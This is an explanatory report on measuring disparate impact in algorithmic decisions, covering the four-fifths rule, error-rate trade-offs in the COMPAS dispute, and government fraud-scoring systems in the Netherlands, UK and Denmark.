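The random audits in the tax study serve the same purpose. They partly support the base-rate argument, since Black EITC claimants tended to have more underreported tax. But Elzayn and colleagues found that, at every level of underreporting, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts. The largest amounts belonged disproportionately to claimants who were not Black, which is why a system that perfectly targeted total underreported tax would audit Black claimants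 less often than others.

The argument is stronger for the target the IRS actually used. Black claimants did overclaim refundable credits more often, and selecting perfectly on that basis would produce 55% of the observed gap. A difference in base rates can therefore explain much of the disparity, but only if the IRS can justify concentrating on credits, because the choice of target determines which base rates matter.

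The random audits can miss well-hidden income, although Elzayn and colleagues expect this to matter mainly for the richest taxpayers. The study also covers only how the IRS selects returns to audit, so it can't show whether the agency treats people equally once an audit begins.

Base rates are hardest to establish in policing. Lum and Isaac used a survey of drug use because arrest records depend on where the police have looked. But people may not answer such a survey honestly, and drug use is a poor guide to rates of burglary or assault. Ensign and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the crime rates in their model. Their proof shows that patrol records can be badly wrong about where crime occurs, but a police force would need other evidence, such as victim surveys, to measure the error in its own records.

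## How is disparate impact measured, and why do the measures disagree?

The simplest measures of disparate impact compare selection rates, so they can be calculated without knowing whether the decisions were right. If an agency grants a benefit to 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75.

The four-fifths rule in American employment law comes from guidelines on hiring and promotion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. According to EEOC (2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

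Raghavan and Kim (2026) explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule guided the agencies' enforcement priorities and was never a legal definition of discrimination. They add that courts regard a ratio below 0.8 as neither necessary nor sufficient to show disparate impact. Software vendors and auditors nevertheless adopted the rule as a general test of fairness, even in fields such as lending and housing that the guidelines did not cover.

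The four-fifths rule is also losing its official standing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to take race into account. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2-1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. The law against disparate impact in employment remains, so employers and courts still need a way to measure it.

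### Chance, sample size and cutoffs

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. The ratio of female to male hiring rates is 0.67 at both firms, but one had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had only ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have suggested discrimination against men.

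A significance test asks how often a gap this large would arise by chance if the groups had the same underlying rate. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ members and selection rates r₁ and r₂, a common test calculates:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r is the selection rate for the two groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

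With 100 applicants of each sex, z is 1.6, so even the larger firm's gap falls short of statistical significance. With 1,000 of each, z would be 5.2, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. With only ten of each, the gap is one hire, and two groups with the same 25% chance of being hired would differ by at least that much about 80% of the time. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) ran simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups did not differ.

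In large public agencies, a gap between groups can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a tax authority audits 10.1% of one group and 10.0% of another, with a million people in each, the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.4). An assessment needs both a significance test, which shows whether a gap is likely to be real, and the difference or ratio, which shows how big it is.

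The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. Raghavan and Kim point out that hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.75. Hiring 90% and 73% passes, with a ratio of 0.81, although the second gap affects far more people.

An agency that turns scores into decisions can therefore change the ratio by moving the cutoff. In the table, both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but group A's average is half a point higher than group B's:

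| Cutoff, measured from B's average | A passing | B passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 84% | 0.90 |
| 0 | 69% | 50% | 0.72 |
| +1 | 31% | 16% | 0.51 |

The scores are the same in every row, so a developer who has to pass a four-fifths test could choose the lowest cutoff without changing the ranking. Raghavan and Kim also describe developers who repeatedly remove data and rebuild a model until it passes. Using the test as a target in this way risks metric gaming.

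### Counting flags or clean passes

The four-fifths rule was written for hiring, where selection is good for the person selected. Its ratio of selection rates is harder to interpret for fraud checks, where being selected is a burden.

Suppose an agency flags 10% of one group and 5% of another. The first group is twice as likely to be flagged. But 90% of the first group and 95% of the second are not flagged, and the ratio of those rates is 0.95, which passes the four-fifths rule. When an agency flags few people, nearly everyone in every group is left alone, so the ratio of unflagged rates is always close to 1. By the lower estimate in the tax audit study, Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 times the rate of others, but the ratio for not being audited was 0.99.

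Applying the rule mechanically to flags would wrongly make the less-flagged group appear disadvantaged, because its "selection rate" is only half of the highest rate.

Two other measures avoid this problem. The difference in rates is five percentage points whichever outcome the agency counts. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of being flagged, is (10/90) / (5/95) = 2.1, and counting the other outcome gives the reciprocal. Neither measure shows whether a gap is acceptable. Stating the burden as a count helps with that judgment. Here, the first group undergoes 50 more checks per 1,000 people than the second.

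### Whom to compare, and at which stage

The ratio between two groups' selection rates depends on which population the rates are calculated over. In a hypothetical town with 10,000 residents in each of two groups, 2,000 people in the first group and 1,000 in the second claim a benefit. If the agency checks 10% of claims from each group, the ratio of the groups' rates is 1 among claimants. Among residents it is 2, because checks reach 2% of the first group and 1% of the second. Comparing claimants tests the rule that selects claims, while comparing residents shows how the burden of checks is distributed across the town.

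The applicant pool may also be misleading. The 1978 guidelines warn that an employer's conduct may have discouraged some people from applying, or that special recruitment may have brought in an unusual mix of applicants. If a benefit agency frightened honest claimants away, its selection rates would not count them.

Analysts often narrow the comparison further, to people who are alike in relevant ways. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes how New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that Apple's credit card discriminated against women. The bank could explain the disputed decisions by factors such as credit score, income and missed payments. After a regression analysis, which compares applicants while holding other factors constant, the regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

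This method can separate the effect of a lending rule from differences in applicants' finances. But holding a factor constant also hides any disparity that comes through that factor. If past discrimination has lowered a group's credit scores, comparing people with equal scores will not show that harm. Chien and colleagues call the wider problem "cascading algorithmic bias", because one company's score can become an input to another's decisions about housing, insurance or jobs.

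Disparities can also build up across the stages of a single process. Suppose applicants for a benefit must pass an identity check, a document check and an interview, and one group passes each at 85% of the other's rate. Every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the group's overall success rate is about 61% of the other's (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

Looking only at the final result can also mislead. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies usually examined separate stages only if the whole process had an adverse impact. An employer could therefore offset an unfair test with a generous interview, which would not help people who had already failed the test. Raghavan and Kim add that an early screening tool may pass equal shares of each group but rank one group lower, which can hurt that group's members later if interviewers see the rankings.

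### Estimating race when nobody recorded it

All of these comparisons require the analyst to know who belongs to which group. Many organisations do not record race, and some American lenders are generally forbidden to ask about it. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting employers' demographic data, so the gap in American records may soon grow.

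Investigators often estimate missing race data with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. Suppose 40% of Americans with a certain surname are Black, so the odds that a person with that surname is Black are 2 to 3. The person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of everyone else, so a Black American is three times as likely as another American to live there. Multiplying the odds by three gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. The method assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives.

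Such probabilities may be accurate on average and still give a biased estimate of a disparity. Take two districts of equal size, where group X makes up 80% of the East and 20% of the West. An agency flags 9% of people in the East and 6% in the West, but does not know who belongs to X. Two very different situations fit these figures:

- The flags follow group membership. The agency flags 10% of X and 5% of others in both districts, a gap of 5 percentage points.
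- The flags follow the district. The agency flags 9% of everyone in the East and 6% of everyone in the West. Overall that is 8.4% of X and 6.6% of others, a gap of 1.8 points.

One common method counts each person in the East as 80% a member of X and 20% a non-member. It gives a gap of 1.8 points in both situations, which is too low in the first. Another method fits a straight line to the flag rate against the probability of belonging to X. It gives 5 points in both situations, which is too high in the second. If group and district both affect the flag rate in the same direction, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues used this reasoning to obtain their lower and upper estimates of the racial gap in tax audits.

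Assigning each person to their most likely group is simpler, but it treats each guess as certain. In this example, it would put everyone in the East in X and give a gap of 3 points, which is wrong in both situations. Chien and colleagues note that investigators still lack good ways to carry the uncertainty in estimated race through to their final measure of disparate impact.

### Comparing mistakes

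Unequal selection rates may reflect a real difference between groups, so an analyst who knows the true outcomes can compare mistakes instead.

**Equal false positive rates** mean that people without the outcome are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in every group. This is the rate an honest claimant would care about before applying.

**Equal false discovery rates** mean that a flag is equally likely to be wrong in each group. An official deciding how seriously to take a flag would care more about this figure. Researchers often express it as positive predictive value (PPV), which is one minus the false discovery rate.

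**Calibration** applies to scores rather than flags. A score is calibrated if, among people given a 30% risk, about 30% in each group have the outcome. For a tool that uses categories such as 1 to 10, the usual test is whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group.

All three requirements sound reasonable, and few people outside statistics noticed that they could conflict until a dispute arose over a tool used in American courts.

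### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida. Reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and looked for new arrests over the following two years. In their main comparison they counted scores of 5 or more, which the developer labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending:

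| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

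The developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Black and white defendants with a medium or high score were rearrested at similar rates, so such a score meant about the same for both groups. The false discovery rate was slightly lower for Black defendants. Three criminal justice researchers supported the company in a rejoinder, *False positives, false negatives, and false analyses*.

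Later work found that both sides' calculations were broadly correct. Narayanan (2026) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS satisfies calibration, which may be incompatible with equal error rates. Researchers soon proved that this conflict is unavoidable for any imperfect tool when base rates differ.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this changes the base rates and false discovery rates but has little effect on the false positive rates central to ProPublica's story.

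### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with an identity that follows from the definitions. Take N people with a base rate of p. The number of people correctly flagged is:

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

FNR is the false negative rate. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The number of people wrongly flagged is therefore:

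false positives = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing this by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward County figures fit:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first term, the odds of a new arrest, is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. If the other two terms were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would also be 1.63 times as large. If both groups had COMPAS's overall false discovery rate (38.6%) and false negative rate (37.4%), the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. On these figures, the difference in recorded base rates is enough to produce most of the gap that ProPublica found.

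A tool could equalise the false positive and false discovery rates, but only by making the false negative rates very different. If it caught 80% of white reoffenders, for example, it could catch only 49% of Black reoffenders. All three rates can be equal if the base rates are equal, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, which makes the false positive rate zero for every group.

A related theorem covers scores, without any threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider three conditions:

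- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof starts from the fact that, if scores are calibrated, a group's scores must add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of those without it. For a group with base rate p:

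p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

With a base rate of 50%, this simplifies to x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 25%, it becomes 3x = 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations must hold, so x must be 0 and y must be 1. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also show that the three conditions can all hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. However, a small difference in base rates may require only a small departure from equality, so the theorem is not a reason for an agency to skip measuring how large its disparities are.

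### What error rates can hide

A gap in false positive rates does not necessarily mean that a tool treats similar people differently. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that these rates depend heavily on how risk is spread within each group. An invented example shows why. Everyone has a true risk of either 60% or 20%, the tool knows each person's risk exactly, and a court flags anyone above 50%:

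| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 50 | 20 |
| People at 20% risk, none flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |

Group A has three times the false positive rate, although the court applies one threshold to everyone and makes no mistake about anyone's risk. The court could equalise the rates only by treating people with the same risk differently. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalising false positive rates while detaining the same number of people would increase violent crime by released defendants by about 7%.

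False positive rates can also be manipulated. If the police arrested another 100 members of group A with a 20% risk of reoffending, 80 of whom would not reoffend, the group's false positive rate would fall from 33% to 14%, even though nobody would be better off.

Calibration also has a weakness, because a tool can satisfy it while ignoring relevant information. The average risk in group A is 40%, so a tool that gave every member a score of 40% would be calibrated. A court with a threshold of 35% would then flag all 100 members, including 50 whose true risk is 20%. Someone who wanted to discriminate could leave out the relevant information on purpose.

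Poor data can have the same effect by accident. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. An agency that selects the highest scores is therefore likely to pick too few people from those groups. If a programme used the scores to offer help to everyone above 50%, group A would get nothing, even though half its members have a risk of 60%.

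All of these measures except selection rates also rely on the recorded outcome. COMPAS was tested against new arrests, which don't prove guilt and don't capture every crime. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch 90% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 36% and 24%. A tool calibrated to those records will look fair by Northpointe's standard but overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's. ProPublica's measure has the same problem because some of its "false positives" may have committed crimes without being caught. The Broward County data are not enough to determine how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

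Narayanan raises a more basic objection by asking whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. It might still be wrong to jail people for crimes they have not committed, or to use a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge. Comparing groups would not reveal these wrongs if they affected every group equally.

Narayanan sees a similar problem in hiring, where companies advertise that their software has passed a bias audit but do not let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. A tool that chose applicants at random would probably pass such an audit. Group measures can also miss how people use a score. Narayanan cites research from Kentucky, where risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed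 cities did, not because the score was more biased.

Narayanan regards equal error rates as meaningful, but thinks fairness measures should be used only as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, never as constraints that a model has to satisfy. This fits the COMPAS case, where the gap in false positive rates was a good reason to investigate but could not show whether the cause was the tool, the policing or the defendants' circumstances.

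### Choosing a measure by the harm

Because no tool can usually satisfy every measure, an agency has to decide which mistakes matter most. That depends mainly on how it uses the score:

| Use of the score | Main harm | Most relevant comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks, detention | Innocent people face a burden | False positive rates |
| Rationed help | People in need are missed | False negative rates |
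| Scores shown to an official | The official misreads the risk | Calibration |
| Outcomes unknown or unreliable | Errors cannot be counted | Selection rates, with random checks where possible |

Amsterdam made this kind of choice when it tested a model for checking welfare applications and focused on people who were wrongly flagged. The false discovery rate is still useful as a second measure for a fraud check, because if flags are wrong far more often in one group, the agency is checking that group on weaker evidence.

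Equality between groups should not be the only aim. A court in Broward County could have equalised the false positive rates by wrongly flagging many more white defendants, which would have helped nobody. An agency therefore needs to look at how high each group's rate is, as well as the gap between groups.

Equal error rates can still produce unequal harm, because a false positive may mean a one-day delay for one person and a missed rent payment for another. For detention, the harm may be so great that the threshold for detaining anyone matters more than the comparison between groups. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough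 to justify detaining them. If they are right, equalizing error rates would not justify the detentions.

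## What happened when governments scored people for benefit fraud?

The Dutch benefits office pays childcare benefit to parents during the year, works out the correct amount afterwards and reclaims any excess. In 2013 news broke that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded tougher checks. Over the following years the office, which was then part of the tax authority, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and reclaimed far more than many of them owed. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes.

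In the childcare benefits affair, the risk model only helped the office choose which parents to check. The law and officials' decisions determined what happened to those parents next, though people often cite the affair as a warning about algorithms because the office used a model.

### How a small error became a large debt

Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and officials read the law as requiring them to repay the entire benefit if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare cost a family €10,000 a year and the benefit covered 90% of it, or €9,000, but the parents could prove they had paid only €800 of their €1,000 share. They had shown costs of €9,800, and 90% of that is €8,820, so a proportionate rule would have reclaimed €180, whereas the benefits office reclaimed the whole €9,000.

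A parent with the same gap in several years could owe tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount instead.

If officials recorded that a parent had acted with "intent or gross negligence", the parent could not get an affordable plan for repaying the debt. The office also investigated whole groups at once. If it suspected a childminding agency of fraud, it could stop the benefits of all the agency's customers without examining each case. Sandra Palmen, now the junior minister in charge of compensation, was a senior lawyer at the tax authority in 2017. That year she advised her managers to compensate the families in one such investigation, but they did not follow her advice.

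### What the risk model added

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model scored childcare benefit applications for risk of inaccuracy. It learned from past applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official examined the highest-scoring applications and could change the amount before the office paid it.

Human review gave parents little protection. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that the official reviewing an application received no information about why it had scored highly. It also describes a feedback loop in which the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and then adapted to the results.

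The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the office used nationality. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had repeatedly misled investigators, Nextens reported. In July 2020 the regulator concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, according to a report published by the Dutch senate, Eerste Kamer (2024). The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

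The office had already stopped using the model in November 2019, but only because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. According to a minister's letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, managers formally ended its use in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection rules. The office had not properly described the privacy risks, and it did not approve the required assessment until March 2021.

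It is still unclear how many of the affected parents the model selected. The criteria for compensation suggest that much of the harm did not depend on it. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen lists five signs that the office was biased against an individual parent:

- It stopped the benefit without an individual assessment.
- It demanded too wide a range of documents.
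- It conducted a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It found that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Officials could do all of these things to a parent whether the parent was selected by a model, an anonymous tip or chance. A fairer model would have spread the checks differently, but a parent who was checked could still have ended up with a €9,000 debt over a missing €200.

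In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unparalleled wrong" in which ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021.

### How many victims, and how much compensation?

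By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The recovery programme's total budget of €11.3 billion also covers help with debts and payments to children and former partners.

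The number of recognised parents is an inexact count of the people harmed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven people closely involved, reported that at least 20,000 of these parents were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Palmen called this account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the office stopped because they had supposedly not answered its letters. Palmen argues that the postal records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied.

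Her argument is a good reason not to take away anyone's compensation because of those records. But it does not establish the true number of victims, and she has ruled out reassessing the parents to find it. A quick first check also wrongly rejected about 14,740 of the recognised parents, who qualified only after a fuller review.

Ministerie van Financiën reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had decided 31 individual complaints about the benefits office. The institute found indirect racial discrimination in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. Parents chose to bring these complaints, so the proportions may not apply to everyone affected.

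Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as lost income or a forced house sale. More than 20,000 had applied for it by June 2026, and the government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. One of the main routes, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The Council of State concluded in December that it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on these losses, and it will keep giving the benefits office a standard two weeks when a decision is overdue, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

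The state may also owe more to the victims' children, who have so far received fixed payments of up to €10,000. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling on behalf of three parties in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

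### SyRI and the right to privacy

The same court had stopped a different Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), in February 2020. SyRI let public bodies combine their records to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. A 2014 law allowed them to link 17 categories of data, including work, benefits, debts, housing and education. The system replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model and reported the people or addresses that seemed suspicious.

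Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. The court accepted that the government had a legitimate reason to fight fraud and could use new technology for it. But it ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the law did not strike a fair balance between the fight against fraud and the intrusion into people's lives. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and it did not automatically tell people that SyRI had processed their data. As a result, people had little chance to correct mistakes, and the court could not check how the system worked.

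The ruling was about privacy and did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The court saw a risk of discrimination, since the government had used the system only in "problem districts", but the secrecy prevented the court from testing whether any discrimination had occurred. The government did not appeal. The ruling removed the legal basis for SyRI but did not forbid risk scoring in general, and Rotterdam kept using its own model for more than a year.

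### Inside Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Outsiders know far more about this model than about most others because the city eventually gave it to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. Its *Methodology* explains how the model worked and what the journalists did with it.

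The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills, money problems and caseworkers' personal judgements, some of them about a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. Each tree checked up to nine things about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, and each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some had to send in bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

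The label was whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules, and it did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. The training data covered about 12,700 people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of people on welfare. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

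The city's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, the model's rate would be about 32%. In 1,000 investigations, using the model would uncover about 105 more breaches than random selection, but about 680 of the people investigated would have broken no rules.

Lighthouse Reports measured disparities in two ways. The simpler test compared real groups in the training data, such as parents and non-parents, and counted how many of each were above the cutoff for the top 10% of scores. The second test isolated the effect of a single input. To test gender, for example, the journalists made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. About 9% of people were above the cutoff when marked as men, and about 11% when marked as women. Nothing else differed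 between the copies, so gender alone made a woman 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

The two tests can give very different results. About 17% of parents were above the cutoff, but when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child and left everything else the same, only about 11% of people were. Most of the disparity for parents therefore came from other features that parents tended to share, such as a past relationship.

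Language had a larger effect. About 20 of the model's inputs described it, and setting them to poor Dutch instead of good Dutch for everyone made people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. The model did not use ethnicity, but poor Dutch is a strong proxy for a migrant background among people on welfare.

The journalists then changed several inputs at once. When they changed every record to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of people, over five times the share it flagged when every record described a single Dutch man. Changing only a few fields may have created some profiles that rarely or never occur in real life. The experiment covered only the version of the model the city used in 2020 and 2021.

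Lighthouse Reports showed that Rotterdam's model gave some groups higher scores. It could not show whether those groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them, because Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the data had broken the rules.

An agency can fairly reply that human selection is biased too. Rotterdam selected people using the model, a random sample and thematic investigations, which could target everyone in a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. But the city trained the model on the results of all three methods, so it was not a neutral replacement for human judgement. Random selection avoids the bias in both human selection and the model, but in Rotterdam it would have found about a third fewer breaches than the model did.

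Rotterdam's code included a test for disparate impact by gender, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The city says that other internal checks revealed bias, which it could not remove despite changing the inputs four times. It suspended the model in 2021 and later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Earlier, an Accenture paper had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023).

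The city had at first refused to release the model, saying fraudsters could use it to game the system. The journalists answered that people cannot change their age, the input that mattered most. This answer is strong for age but weaker for facts that people report themselves, such as who lives with them.

### What other countries have let outsiders test

Rotterdam disclosed unusually much. Investigators in other countries have had to work with whatever part of the evidence they could get:

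| System | What outsiders obtained | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Universal Credit advances | Parts of the department's own fairness analyses | Race, sex and religion, and the size of most disparities |
| Denmark, pensions and family benefits | Censored design documents | Which groups the models flagged, and how often they were wrong about each |
| France, family and welfare benefits | Code for older versions of the model | What investigators found about the people it flagged |
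| Sweden, parental benefit | Results of checks on about 6,000 people | The model itself |

### The UK: "always a human"

In February 2024 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) analysed its model for Universal Credit advances. It found statistically significant disparities for all four characteristics it tested: age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department did not test race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, but the DWP had blacked out details such as which age groups the model referred more often.

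The published version therefore shows that the disparities were unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether they were large. Only the nationality disparity is known to be large, because a later analysis found the 2.27-to-1 gap in referrals between non-UK and UK nationals.

DWP said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because "it is always a human" who decides. This safeguard is better than the Dutch one because DWP's officials do not know which cases the model sent them, so they have less reason to assume that the claimant is guilty. Dutch officials knew that an application had a high score but not why.

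However, a human decision does not undo the selection. Officials refused about the same share of referred requests in both groups, so non-UK nationals were also about 2.27 times as likely to have DWP delay a request for review and then pay it. The median delay was one day, so the harm to each person was usually small, but the same disparity would matter much more in a system that stopped people's benefits during an investigation.

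DWP also said it expected disparities for age and disability, because both are linked to a higher rate of Universal Credit payments. Higher payments could justify more checks, since mistakes would cost more, but they are not evidence that older or disabled people make more false claims. DWP could test for this with random checks, but it has no formal programme of them.

For nationality, the equal refusal rates give the department some support, because they suggest that referrals were about as likely to be right for both groups. COMPAS's developer defended its tool in the same way. But this defence assumes that the officials' refusals were correct. If officials doubted honest foreign claimants more readily, the refusal rates could be equal even though the model referred foreign claimants on weaker evidence.

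DWP planned to repeat its analysis every quarter, but its 2025 assessment could test only one protected trait, age. Computer Weekly reported that, according to Big Brother Watch, the department's documents show "consistent, statistically significant bias" in the advances model and disparities in several pilot tools. DWP still uses the advances model.

### Denmark: scores that the agency overwrites

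Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses several models to look for fraud. "Really Single" estimates whether people who claim extra money as single pensioners or single parents actually have a partner. One input is whether a person's living arrangements are "atypical", a term the law does not clearly define. Amnesty International points out that this could single out multigenerational households, which are common among migrants, and disabled people who live apart from their spouses.

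The agency uses "Model Abroad" to look for people who have moved abroad without telling it. The model prioritizes people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Ties abroad are plausibly relevant to whether someone has emigrated, but a person can just as easily move to a country inside the area, such as Germany or Sweden, so the model's purpose does not explain why only ties outside it should count.

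Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened because of Model Abroad did not involve fraud, according to Fortune (2024). Without random checks for comparison, this false discovery rate does not prove that the model is useless. It also does not show whether the model was wrong more often about migrants than about others.

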